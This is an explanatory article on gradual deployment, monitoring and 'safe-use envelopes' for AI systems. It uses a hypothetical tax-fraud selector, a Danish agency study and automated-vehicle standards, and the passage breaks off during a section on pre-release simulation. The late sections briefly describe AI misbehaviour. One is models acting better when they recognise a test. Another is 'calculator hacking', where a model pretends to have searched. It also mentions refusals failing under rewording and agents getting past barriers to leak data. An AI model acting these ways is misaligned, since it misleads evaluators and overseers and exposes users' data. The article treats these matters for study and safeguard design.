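# Monitoring and gradual deployment of AI systems: how use reveals effects on values, and when to redesign or prohibit

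## What problem are monitoring and gradual deployment meant to solve?

Monitoring and gradual deployment are ways to introduce an artificial intelligence (AI) system when nobody can be sure beforehand what effects its use will have. In gradual (or incremental) deployment, an organisation first introduces the system to a few users or for a narrow set of tasks, then bases each expansion on the results of the previous step. Monitoring means watching the system and the people it affects for as long as it is in use. Both practices are part of a larger proposal that an organisation should let an AI system operate only within stated limits (a "safe-use envelope"), widen those limits as evidence comes in, and redesign or withdraw the system if the evidence turns bad.

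The proposal aims to protect values as well as technical reliability. In this literature, a *value* is something people hold to be good or worth respecting, such as fairness, privacy, autonomy or safety. When using a system promotes or damages a value, that effect is a *value consequence*, whether or not the designers intended it. A program can fully meet its specification, never crash, and still have bad value consequences. For example, it may send inspectors to one group of people far more often than to another for no good reason.

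Tests before release catch some problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that certain problems with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser) may appear only in real use, so evaluations before deployment are inadequate for detecting them. Its example is reliance on out-of-date information, a fairly ordinary fault. Effects on values are harder to anticipate, because they also depend on who uses the system and on what people do differently because it exists.

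### Designing for values

The case for monitoring AI systems in this way grew partly out of value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes the method's central concern as bringing human values into technical design systematically and from the start. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, they work out what a value such as fairness means in the case at hand. In empirical investigations, they study the people concerned and the setting in which they live or work. In technical investigations, they examine how the features of an existing or planned technology help or hinder the relevant values.

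Value sensitive design also requires designers to consider people who rarely or never use a system but are affected by it. Friedman and her co-authors call these people indirect stakeholders, and those who interact with the system direct stakeholders. In a tax office, the civil servant using the system is a direct stakeholder and the taxpayer whose file is being processed is an indirect one. The two may want different things, and even one person's values can conflict. The method gives designers ways to work with these conflicts but no formula for settling them, and its motto is "progress, not perfection". *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports that some critics consider the method less robust because it rests on no specific ethical theory.

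To help designers decide which values to design for, Friedman and her colleagues once proposed a list of thirteen, from human welfare and privacy to courtesy and calmness. Other researchers prefer to ask the stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, point out that both approaches can miss values. A list can omit whatever matters in a particular place, while stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, or the designers may never find the right people to ask. Even without machine learning, then, a system's use will affect some values that nobody had written down, and machine learning makes this problem worse.

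### The tax-fraud selector

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the problem with an imaginary case. A tax department wants software to help civil servants pick out the declarations that need extra scrutiny, so it builds an artificial neural network. The input units represent facts about a declaration and the person who filed it: the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and perhaps age, sex and home address. A single output unit gives a yes or a no. Hidden units connect the inputs to the output, and the weights of the connections are set through training rather than by a programmer. The department might train the network to reproduce the choices of experienced civil servants, or it might feed back which of the scrutinised cases turned out to involve fraud, so that the network learns to select the cases most likely to be fraudulent.

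The department wants the selector to be free from bias, which in this context means that it should not systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. A conscientious team can do a good deal about this at the drawing board:

- It removes ethnicity from the inputs.
- It removes proxies, variables that stand in for ethnicity without naming it. Postal codes are the usual suspect.
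- It checks that the training data represent the population.
- It avoids training on the past judgments of civil servants, in case those judgments carried prejudices of their own.

None of this guarantees that the network will select declarations without bias. After training, it may behave as though it followed a rule that nobody encoded and that is hard to identify from its variables. Umbrello and van de Poel don't specify such a rule, but suppose the network tends to select declarations that combine irregular earnings, one particular exemption and a recent change of address. A tax office may properly consider each of these facts, but together they might happen to pick out mostly honest seasonal workers from a single minority.

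Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias *emergent* and *opaque*. It is emergent because it results from how the system learned, and its designers neither intended nor foresaw it. It is opaque because a person who inspects the algorithm may not find it. Design-time checks can miss this kind of bias because they rely mostly on the designers' good intentions and on careful inspection of the finished product.

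The bias could be detected even if the network is opaque. Somebody who counted the selected taxpayers by ethnic group, and compared honest taxpayers across groups, could find the pattern without understanding any of the network's weights. But the office deleted ethnicity from its data, for good reasons, and may no longer have the information needed for this check. Umbrello and van de Poel see a partial technical remedy in training the network for fairness as well as for finding fraud, which they think could make a biased outcome much less likely. This remedy only works for values that the designers have already thought of and found a way to measure.

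A system that goes on learning after release can also move away from values that its designers successfully built in. Umbrello and van de Poel say that the system may then "disembody" those values. Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay, which was meant to adapt through use, comes close to a real example. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) recount in *How to Design AI for Social Good* that Tay learned how to reply to tweets from Twitter users while it was running, and soon repeated the offensive language that some of them fed it.

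The word "disembody" presupposes a view about how a technology comes to embody a value, and philosophers disagree about that. On one account, it does so through its functional properties together with its designers' intentions. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that this account makes the embedded values hard to know and doesn't allow them to change. Klenk instead starts from what an artefact makes people more likely to do in given circumstances, which depends partly on the artefact and partly on things outside it. If Klenk is right, the same selector could carry different values in two tax offices without any change to its weights, and its designer would have to examine how it works in both offices to know which values it carried.

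The drift that Umbrello and van de Poel describe can happen only in a system that keeps learning. A developer can rule it out, at least until the next version, by freezing the network's weights before release. The argument for monitoring a frozen system has to rest on changes outside it, above all in how people behave. Umbrello and van de Poel's second example, an app for the COVID-19 pandemic, is mostly about such changes.

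### Four phases, the last of them open-ended

They set that example inside a revised version of value sensitive design, with four phases that designers repeat as often as necessary.

The first is *context analysis*, in which designers study the setting, its norms and its stakeholders, since these affect what a value means there. The second is *value identification*, for which Umbrello and van de Poel name three sources. The values that the system should actively promote come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The values that any AI system should respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how the system works and that someone is accountable for it). Other values come from the particular context.

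In the third phase, designers turn values into *design requirements*, and the kind of requirement depends partly on the source of the value. A value to promote usually becomes a target to achieve as far as possible, while a value to respect more often becomes a boundary that the design may not cross. In the tax office, finding more fraud would be a target and freedom from bias a boundary, so the department could not defend a biased selector by citing the extra revenue.

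The fourth phase is *prototyping*. In ordinary value sensitive design, this means mock-ups, prototypes and field deployments. Umbrello and van de Poel extend it to the whole life of the system, because a system that meets all its requirements at launch can later fail to achieve the values it was built for, or have side effects that involve values nobody had considered. Either problem is grounds for redesign and another iteration of the cycle. The second is more awkward for an organisation, because it has to reconsider its list of values when its engineers had expected to change only the code.

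In April 2020 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal disease control agency, asked citizens to share health data through an app called Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"). Umbrello and van de Poel discuss it under the heading of contact tracing, although by their own description it used donated data such as heart rate, sleep, body temperature and postal code to map likely infections. Much of their discussion draws on the wider debate about tracing apps. They applied their method to the app retrospectively, so the case shows how the method works but is not evidence that it would have produced a better app.

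Some of the contact-tracing app's effects on values have little to do with machine learning. Use of the app was voluntary, but scholars warned that employers might come to require it, or that public transport might admit only people who had it. People who wanted to keep their freedom of movement might then switch off their phones and conceal contacts. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and experts wrote to the government about the risks of a tracing app, including stigmatisation and a false sense of security. People who trusted the app might keep less distance from one another, and infections would rise. Engineers can protect privacy to some extent with pseudonyms, local storage and automatic deletion of data, but they have no comparable code to prevent a false sense of security. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that such effects on behaviour are very hard, and perhaps impossible, to predict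 reliably without at least a small test among real users.

They advise running a series of trials, starting with mock-ups and moving to larger and larger settings, much as medical researchers do with new drugs. If a trial reveals a new value, the cycle should start again. They concede that the emergency invited immediate release, but think releasing immediately may prove to have been unwise. They do not estimate the harm a delay would have caused, which is a large omission in a pandemic.

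The comparison with drugs is helpful up to a point, but some effects on values appear only at scale, and small trials will miss them however well researchers run them. Fifty patients can reveal a good deal about what a drug does to the body, because it acts on each of them separately. A trial of a tracing app with fifty users will show whether people understand the screen and perhaps whether they grow careless. It can't show whether employers will demand that workers use the app, because no employer will require an app that hardly anyone has.

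### What a passed test proves

Umbrello and van de Poel took the idea of testing in steps from Floridi and colleagues, who reviewed 27 projects that used AI for social ends and identified seven factors essential to doing this well. The first is "falsifiability and incremental deployment". They define a *critical requirement* as a condition, such as safety, without which a system could not or should not operate. A requirement is *falsifiable* if developers have specified it so that an empirical test could show that the system fails it. The requirement "the selector is fair" could, for example, be made falsifiable by specifying that honest taxpayers in every region face the same chance of scrutiny, within two percentage points.

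Deployment then proceeds as follows:

1. Developers make sure that the most critical requirements and assumptions are falsifiable.
2. They test these in safe, protected settings.
3. If the tests disprove none of them, the developers test in wider and wider contexts, or test further requirements that are less critical.
4. All the while, they stand ready to halt or modify the deployment as soon as hazardous or other unwanted effects appear.

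The cycle of monitoring and gradual deployment responds to a limit of testing. To be certain that a system is safe, developers would have to test it in every possible context, and by then they would already have deployed it everywhere. But a single failed test is enough to show that a system does not meet a critical requirement. Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that developers can know when a system is not trustworthy but never that it is.

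The asymmetry is sound, but it doesn't quite support the cycle on its own. If passing tests gave no reason for confidence, there would be no more reason to widen the release of a system that had passed a hundred than of one that had passed none. Floridi and colleagues write of levels of trustworthiness improving as testing goes on. This sensibly adds the idea that passing severe tests is some evidence of trustworthiness, though not proof. They don't say how strong that evidence is, which anyone deciding whether to take the next step needs to know.

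The fourth step is also more important than its place at the end of the list suggests. Falsification applies only to requirements that somebody has written down, so it doesn't test for effects on values that nobody considered. The cycle provides for those values only through the readiness to stop when "other unwanted effects" appear, which depends on somebody noticing the effect and recognising it as unwanted.

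Developers can try to avoid the risks of the outside world by using mathematics. Formal verification can prove that a program has a certain property, and simulation can cover many cases that are too complex for proof. Floridi and colleagues recommend both but warn against relying on either alone, because the results of both methods hold only under assumptions that may be false in real use.

Their example is software for planning patrols against poachers. In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) describe developing the program, whose name stands for Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. It models rangers and poachers as opponents in a game and computes randomised patrols that favour the places with most animals. The first version left out topography. When the team tried it for three days in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda in 2014, one suggested route crossed a body of water,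 and the patrollers walked round the edge. On a four-day patrol in Malaysia that November, the program's route led north over ground where the change in elevation made the going extremely difficult, so the patrollers took a gentler route to the northwest. Fang and colleagues were surprised that topography mattered so much, since earlier research on such games had left it out.

They redesigned the model to divide the land into fifty-metre squares, rule out very steep slopes, and join ridgelines, streams and river banks into a kind of street map. Rangers find these features easier to walk along, and tigers and poachers use them too, so the change improved the program's choice of where to send patrols as well as the routes it planned. The same trials exposed three other shortcomings, one being that the program treated the density of animals in each place as known and fixed.

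A week of walking had disproved an assumption built into the model, which is about as good a result as field testing gives. It was also an easy case, because a lake is hard to overlook, the people who met the error recognised it at once, and they were free to ignore the instruction. The tax selector has none of these advantages. A taxpayer who receives a letter cannot tell from it that her neighbours received the same letter and people across town did not. Field use reveals an error quickly when someone there can recognise it, but otherwise an organisation has to search for it.

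### The control dilemma

An organisation that has to look for a problem may find it late, when it is harder to correct. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

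Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen lead in petrol or polluted air. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is difficult. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies develop around the first one until nobody can change it without changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that constituencies also form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it.

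As Genus and Stirling complain, later writers have cited the dilemma far more than they have engaged with Collingridge's proposed response, which closely resembles gradual deployment. Because prediction fails, he argued, decision-makers should prefer *corrigible* choices, those whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo, both at little expense. They should keep several options open, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and keep scrutinising a technology after it is established. His proposal resembles that of Floridi and colleagues because he followed Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, and held that no decision is ever finally justified.

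Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that if nobody can foresee a technology's consequences, as Collingridge assumes, there is no way to decide how much to spend on it. Mistakes will certainly happen, but they may be trivial, and when a problem is pressing, a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable. The Robert Koch Institute could have made this argument in April 2020. Monitoring also requires some prediction, if only to decide what to monitor. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for instruments to measure it. Croy thinks such prediction is usually possible, because what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the motor car.

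The reply seems right about fairness in the tax office. Nobody today can claim that bias against minorities was unforeseeable, and a department that deploys a selector without a way to detect such bias has chosen to do without one. But Croy's objection still applies to values that nobody has thought of yet.

Gradual deployment responds to Collingridge's dilemma by trying to reveal a system's effects while the system is still easy to change. It cannot keep change easy indefinitely. As the selector spreads from one regional office to ten, the department learns more about what it does, but the civil servants who chose files by hand move on to other work and the budget comes to depend on the revenue.

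## What is a safe-use envelope, and how is one drawn?

A system's safe-use envelope is the set of limits on its tasks, inputs, outputs, users, places and permissions. An organisation that wants to widen a system's use in steps has to set these limits for the first step. For the tax-fraud selector, the department must decide which declarations the software may read, who may see its suggestions, and what the department may do to a taxpayer because of a suggestion. The word "envelope" comes from robotics, where it has a simpler meaning.

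### The robot's reach

The work envelope of an industrial robot is the set of points that its hand or tool can reach. The length of the robot's arm limits this reach, whatever its program does. A welding robot can't tell a person's arm from a car door, so factories shade the envelope on their floor plans and paint stripes around it on the floor. The stripes protect people only if they stay outside them while the robot is running.

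Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, connect this practice with a principle from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). Ashby discussed it in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a paper that first appeared in 1958. "Variety" here means the number of different states something can be in. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the principle as an inequality:

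V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of disturbances that may arrive, and V(R) is the variety of responses the regulator can make to them. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in temperature. V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes that matter. The subtraction works if variety is measured in bits, so that each doubling of the number of states adds one bit.

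Suppose a machine may meet sixteen kinds of disturbance (four bits), has four responses (two bits) and has no buffering. At least two bits of variety (four different outcomes) remain. If only one outcome is acceptable, the machine will sometimes produce an unacceptable one, whichever responses it selects. Engineers can give it more responses or, as the work envelope does, keep twelve of the sixteen disturbances away from it. This may still not be enough, because the law sets only a minimum, and a machine with plenty of responses can select the wrong one.

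The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who later led the work on incremental deployment in AI for social good, extended the term beyond factories. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) gives the dishwasher as an example of a robot that comes with its envelope. It doesn't need to understand dishes, because its makers have enclosed the whole job in a box. Floridi thinks people have been "enveloping the world" in this way for decades without fully realising it. On his account, driverless vehicles are getting around more easily because their surroundings suit them better, not because the vehicles have become intelligent.

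### Limits in place of explanations

Floridi used envelopment to explain when machines succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses it to say when people may acceptably use them. Much of the debate about opaque algorithms concerns how to make them explain themselves. Robbins would rather ask which decisions an opaque algorithm may make at all, and he thinks people can answer that without seeing inside it if they know five things:

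- *Training data*: the examples from which the system learned, and whom those examples leave out.
- *Inputs*: the data that reach the system, including how data from several sensors or sources combine.
- *Function*: what the system is for, which also settles what would count as success.
- *Outputs*: everything the system can do. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs are turns, swerves and braking.
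- *Boundaries*: the range of situations the system can encounter. A robot vacuum cleaner meets one floor of one home, while a robot guide for blind people might meet anything.

Robbins argues mostly from cases. One is a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign. It may do well precisely because it relies on patterns that no dermatologist could put into words, so demanding human reasons could make it worse. Another is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A move may astonish its users, but the output is always a legal Go move, and would be even if someone connected the program to security cameras all over the world. Robbins draws the useful rule that when nobody can foresee the inputs, the outputs must be restricted so that unexpected inputs don't matter.

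Robbins's fullest example is an algorithm that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's speech suggests a cardiac arrest. He considers four outcomes. A correct alarm may save a life, and a false alarm sends an ambulance unnecessarily. A correct "no" leaves the call unchanged. If the algorithm misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins says, the consequences are the same as they would have been without it. A hospital can therefore weigh the risks without knowing how the algorithm works. He contrasts this with a robot that decides the order in which a hospital sees its patients. That robot could receive so many different inputs that nobody could list the possible harms in advance.

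The reasoning about the fourth possibility needs another premise. A missed arrest is no worse than having no machine only if the operator behaves as she would have without it. If the algorithm outputs "no", an operator who has learned to trust it may drop a suspicion she would otherwise have followed up. Knowing the algorithm's inputs and outputs isn't enough to tell whether she will, because that depends on the people who use it, whom Robbins's five items leave out.

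An Australian case supports him better. In *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2020) describe a simple system that calculated welfare debts and began collecting them. Its algorithm was technically explainable, but the debts were wrong because the system combined two incompatible sources of data. Nobody had told the staff or the citizens about the mismatch, so a plain account of the inputs would have helped them more than an explanation of the algorithm.

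Robbins accepts that refusing somebody a loan without giving a reason is arbitrary and unacceptable, and he thinks the same about prison sentences and no-fly lists. He would therefore keep opaque algorithms away from such decisions. An envelope can replace an explanation partly because it excludes the decisions for which people are owed one.

The tax selector falls between the mole and the loan cases. Robbins lists fraud detection among the machines that are already enveloped, but he doesn't discuss what happens to the people it flags. If a civil servant only reads the file, the taxpayer has lost little and may need no explanation of why the network picked her. If the department freezes her refund until she proves her innocence, her situation is much closer to the refused borrower's. The same network could therefore be acceptable in one office and not in another, depending on what officials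 do to the people it flags.

### The Danish Business Authority

Asatiani and colleagues studied how the Danish Business Authority sets such limits. The Authority is a government agency with about 700 staff that runs Denmark's business register and checks company accounts. It set up a Machine Learning Lab in 2017. Between August 2018 and October 2020, the researchers conducted 21 interviews with 14 people, nine of them from the lab, and studied the records of eight projects. One of the researchers also worked inside the agency, which paid half the cost of his doctorate. They had not planned to study envelopment, but after two rounds of analysis they noticed that the agency's practice resembled Robbins's proposal, and they then sorted their findings under his headings.

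The clearest boundary came from a project called Signature. A neural network classified images of company formation documents as physically signed, digitally signed or unsigned. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the network classified the toy as a signed document. This illustrates Ashby's point, since the network had only three possible answers and none of them fitted a toy. The lab put a filter in front of the network to remove any image that was not a photograph of a paper document.

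For training data, the agency refused to use models that keep learning from new data. It trained a model, froze it, and accepted that the model would not improve until staff retrained it. This prevents the drift that Umbrello and van de Poel worry about, but it creates regular work for data scientists and case workers (the staff who handle companies' files). The frozen model also reflects the world as it was when its training data was collected. One case worker recalled a year when many bakeries committed fraud. Other departments still wanted a machine that would find more cases exactly like an old one, but the people behind those bakeries had moved on to selling flowers or making computers.

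The evidence for input limits is thinner. The main example is a passport-reading program that did badly on pictures users had taken in poor light and at odd angles. The lab improved the results by rotating the images. Asatiani and colleagues count this as envelopment, but it looks more like a repair.

Outputs mattered more. The models produced probability estimates, and a case worker verified every decision that a customer-facing model suggested. Case workers could also adjust the threshold at which some models raised a flag, and could "mute" a model. They muted a model at least once, when they found its output useless, and the lab took it down and retrained it.

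Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of function, the fifth of Robbins's items, and suggest that Danish law had already fixed what each system was for. But the head of the lab came close to discussing it in an interview with them, saying that one model, which drew on data about people's incomes, needed extra governance so that the agency would not go beyond its original intentions.

A division of labour supported these limits. The lab built prototypes, case workers were responsible for checking that a model remained correct, a steering committee decided what went into use, and outside consultants maintained the software. *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, a summary for managers by Penttinen, who co-wrote the study, advises organisations to shift their attention from the model to the system of people, procedures and data around it. The muted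 model supports this advice. Its outputs were of the permitted kind, so a technical limit would not have taken it out of service. Removing it required people who knew the work and had the power to switch it off.

The limits also changed which models the agency would use. Neural networks are often more accurate than simple models but harder to explain. The lab felt able to use one for signatures because a person could check the answer at a glance. If a company asked why the agency had rejected its document, the case worker could reply, "I have looked at the document. It is not signed," without explaining how the network reached its answer. Asatiani and colleagues still warn against starting with an opaque model, since developers can often find one that people can understand and that is about as accurate.

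The agency's nearest equivalent to the tax selector was its Company Registration model, which used the business register, annual statements and VAT reports to estimate the probability that a newly registered company was fraudulent. Fraud is harder to check than a signature because nobody can see it at a glance. A case worker can investigate a flagged company and find good evidence against it, but this doesn't explain why the model flagged that company and passed over another. A model's bias could therefore go unnoticed even if case workers honestly checked every file it selected. Asatiani and colleagues say much less about how the agency handled this problem than about how it handled signatures.

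The study shows that a public body can work with limits of this kind and that its staff believed the limits made opaque models usable. It doesn't show how much harm the limits prevented. The researchers had no similar agency without envelopes for comparison, interviewed none of the companies the models had flagged, and say they could not examine long-term effects. A private firm might have had much more to say about function, because no statute fixes its purposes.

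### Written and enforced limits

The agency checked companies' annual reports against about 160 rules. A company that broke a "full-stop" rule could not file its report until it had corrected the error. Other rules only gave guidance. A user who departed from one saw a warning that most people did things differently, but could ignore it and continue.

The same distinction applies to limits on an AI system. A *written* limit is an instruction that someone may disregard, while an *enforced* limit removes the option. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, draws a similar contrast between chess and football, but to explain where AI can generate its own training data. The rules of chess generate all the legal moves and no others, so a program that follows them can't make an illegal move. In football, people can kick a ball without any rules, and the rules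 only mark some kicks as illegal afterwards. An instruction in a manual not to use a tool for hiring is like a football rule, because staff can still use the tool that way.

Enforced limits are not always better than written ones. A hard stop also blocks honest companies with unusual accounts, and someone has to be able to let them through. But an organisation should know whether its limits are enforced or only written, and it can easily deceive itself when the limit is a person. The Danish agency treated the case worker as the final limit on every customer-facing model. One of the lab's team leaders explained that this also helped in court, where the agency legally had to present only the case worker's decision, though he wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution too. A less scrupulous office could keep a person in the process for legal cover while she approves whatever the model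 produces, so the limit would look enforced but exist only in writing.

### What automated cars add

Robbins's list covers what an organisation should know about a system before using it, but gives less guidance on what should happen when the system reaches the edge of its envelope while running. Makers of automated vehicles have to deal with this problem, because a car can't simply stop working on a motorway.

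Their vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. It defines a driving system's *operational design domain* as the conditions in which its designers meant it to work, such as road type, location, speed, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. A motorway system might work only on roads with a central barrier, in daylight, in dry weather and below 60 kilometres an hour.

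The standard also sorts driving systems into levels, from 0 for no sustained automation to 5 for a system that can drive wherever a person reasonably could. Levels 3 and 4 best show how a domain works. A level 3 system drives within its domain and alerts a person to take over as it nears the edge, so somebody must remain ready. A level 4 system can't depend on a person taking over. If nobody does, it must bring the car by itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. Faults in the car can also trigger this stop.

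All this depends on the system detecting in time that it is reaching the edge of its domain. A car can compare its position with a map and its speed with a set limit. Thickening fog is harder to judge, and the designers may not have thought to include temporary lane markings among the conditions. If the system can't detect that a condition has failed, it will carry on despite the written limit. J3016 also provides definitions, not a safety test, so a maker who names "light rain" as part of a domain still has to show that the car copes with it.

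Robbins's own standard also seems too strict for driverless cars. He thought a proper envelope for them would need roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and signs that sent signals to the cars. Where such an envelope is too hard to build, he held, using the machine is unethical. Since 2020, however, Waymo has carried members of the public around parts of Phoenix, Arizona, in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. The cars' domain excludes some disturbances, such as unmapped districts, and the cars have to deal with the rest. In Ashby's terms, Waymo reduced the variety of disturbances and increased the variety of responses to handle those that remained. If designers had to know every possible input, using these cars would be unethical whatever their accident record.

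### An envelope for the tax-fraud selector

The tax department can borrow from all of these. Robbins's five items give it most of the headings, the Danish study adds users and the power to mute, and the car engineers add detection and fallback. The figures in this sketch are illustrative.

| Item | Limit | What holds the system to it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Suggest income-tax declarations for a civil servant to examine | A written order from the department; other agencies have no access to the results |
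| Training data | Closed cases from the last three years, plus a random sample of files that nobody had suspected | Frozen weights; only a named team can retrain the network |
| Inputs | Twenty listed fields, without ethnicity or postal code | Software removes every other field before the network runs |
| Outputs | "Examine" or "no suggestion", with at most 2 per cent of declarations selected each month | Software stops passing on suggestions at the cap |
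| Boundaries | Employees and sole traders in one region | A filter rejects all other declarations, much as the Danish filter rejects toys |
| Users | Forty trained civil servants | Individual logins |
| Permissions | Read declarations and add a suggestion to a work list | The program has no right to write to taxpayers or hold back refunds |
| Detecting the edge | A new tax form, a change in the law, or many declarations unlike the training data | Automatic checks for the form and the data; a named lawyer for the law |
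| Fallback | Civil servants choose files by hand and at random | Staff time reserved for the purpose |

The second row includes a random sample because past investigations reveal fraud only among people who were already suspected. A network trained on those cases alone would reproduce investigators' suspicions. Examining some files at random takes the department time, and most of those files will show no fraud.

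Software or access rights can enforce most of these limits, but the limit on function is harder to enforce. Once the list of suggestions exists, a minister may want to use it to check whether the same people are claiming housing benefit, and no filter in the program can stop an official from copying the list. Only an order, or preferably a law, can forbid this.

At first, the fallback is easier to manage than a car's, because nobody crashes if the selector stops working for a month. It gets harder once the people who chose files by hand have moved to other jobs, because the department may then keep using a questionable selector for lack of an alternative. The last row therefore reserves staff time, though a budget office will probably see that time as waste.

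### Assistants and agents

Hardly any row of the table still applies when the system is a general-purpose assistant. Its function is whatever the user asks for, within reason. Its inputs are any text, and often any image or file. It learned from far more material than the department could describe field by field. Its outputs are any text and, if it is an agent, any action its tools allow.

Robbins saw that his conditions would exclude a general AI, but found it reassuring that such a system was "not even on the horizon". Whether or not they count as general AI, assistants that accept almost any request are now in everyday use, so excluding them would mean giving up a lot. Robbins had already seen a smaller version of the problem in the Echo, a home device which Amazon advertised with the slogan "just ask". In 2018 an Echo mistook parts of a couple's private conversation for a string of commands,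 recorded it and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Robbins complained that buyers could not tell what such a device's function was or where its limits lay. Asatiani and colleagues cite him for nearly the opposite point, using such devices as an example of a limited function.

Organisations that deploy assistants mostly rely on three kinds of limit. *Usage rules* forbid certain purposes. *Access tiers* give some capabilities only to certain users, such as those who have verified their identity. *Tool permissions* determine which files an agent can open, which programs it can run and whether it can send anything to the outside world.

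Usage rules are the easiest to write and the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose the tax department gives its clerks an assistant for drafting letters and forbids them to ask it whom to investigate. A busy clerk pastes in thirty declarations and asks which ones look odd, and the assistant tells her. The department now has a second system for selecting whom to investigate, with no list of fields, no cap and no record of whom it picks. The clerk may believe she was only getting help with her reading.

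Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This is stronger than a rule in a manual, since it works even when the user hasn't read the rule. It is weaker than a physical limit, such as the length of a robot's arm, because training only gives the model a tendency to refuse. That tendency may hold for one wording of a request and fail for another, and nobody can check every wording.

Tool permissions come closest to the robot's arm, and they follow Robbins's rule about unforeseeable inputs. If an agent may receive any kind of input, the organisation should restrict what the agent can do in response. An agent that can read the tax archive but has no means of sending data elsewhere can't leak a declaration, even if somebody persuades it to try. This protection depends on the barrier holding, and agents have sometimes got through barriers that their operators believed were closed.

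Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent can safely read confidential files if it has no way to send data out, and it can safely browse the web if it has no confidential data. An agent that does both can send a taxpayer's income to a website. The department therefore has to examine combinations of permissions, and twenty tools already make 190 pairs.

Even a perfect set of permissions governs only what the agent does to files and machines, not how its text affects the reader. Limiting an assistant to "text only" therefore protects computers much better than it protects a person's autonomy. AlphaGo's outputs are safe because a move in Go affects nothing beyond the game, but a paragraph of advice may lead a worried taxpayer to give up a deduction she was entitled to.

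### Harm inside the envelope

Robbins acknowledges that even with the clear limits envelopment provides, a machine can work badly or have an evil function, such as designing a deadly virus. His most difficult example is the gun. People know exactly what goes into a gun and what comes out, and a person controls it, yet its availability has changed what people can do to one another. He thinks the effects on society need a separate evaluation, and that some machines may need to be banned even if they are under control.

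The tax selector could obey every row of the table and still single out honest seasonal workers from one minority. This could happen even if it read only the twenty fields, stayed under the cap, and passed its suggestions to trained civil servants who examined each file carefully. The limits don't prevent this because each row restricts individual outputs or, at most, their total number, while the unfairness lies in how thousands of outputs are distributed among people. A row that capped each group's share of the letters would protect only the groups somebody had listed. Ashby's inequality has a similar gap, since it covers only the outcomes someone has chosen to keep steady.

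The envelope can itself cause harm. Floridi warned in 2011 that people might have to adapt to their machines because nothing else would work. Robbins imagines drivers who can't afford a driverless car and are left with crumbling roads while the money goes into roads for driverless cars. In a symposium on the online forum Syndicate about Floridi's 2023 book, Alessandro Blasimme takes up the book's question of whether human beings are the purpose of this rearrangement or part of the means.

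A tax department would face the question when designing its form. The selector works best with twenty clean fields, so the department removes the box where people used to explain their circumstances. A woman with four employers and a sick child then has to describe her year in categories made for someone with one job. Her declaration looks irregular, and she has nowhere to explain why.

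## How is the envelope widened, and how much use must be observed first?

The tax department's first envelope limits the selector to one region, forty civil servants and a list of suggestions. If the selector seems to work, the department will want to use it in other regions, and later perhaps for other taxes. Organisations usually widen an envelope in fairly standard steps, and each step can reveal effects that the previous one could not. The time needed at each step can largely be calculated, and it is often much longer than people expect.

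### From simulation to general release

Most organisations begin with *simulation*, running the system on recorded or invented cases without acting on the results. The department could try the selector on last year's declarations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does something similar with chat assistants. The researchers cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for twenty kinds of misbehaviour, including "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web.

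A model is less likely to recognise a test made of replayed conversations than one made of hand-written questions, and it may behave better when it recognises a test than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues used a model as a detector, and it classified about 99 per cent or more of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. However, the user's side of a replay is already fixed, so a replay can't show whether a user would believe a false answer and act on it.

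Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. Once this model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only network services, a judging model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the imitation about half the time.

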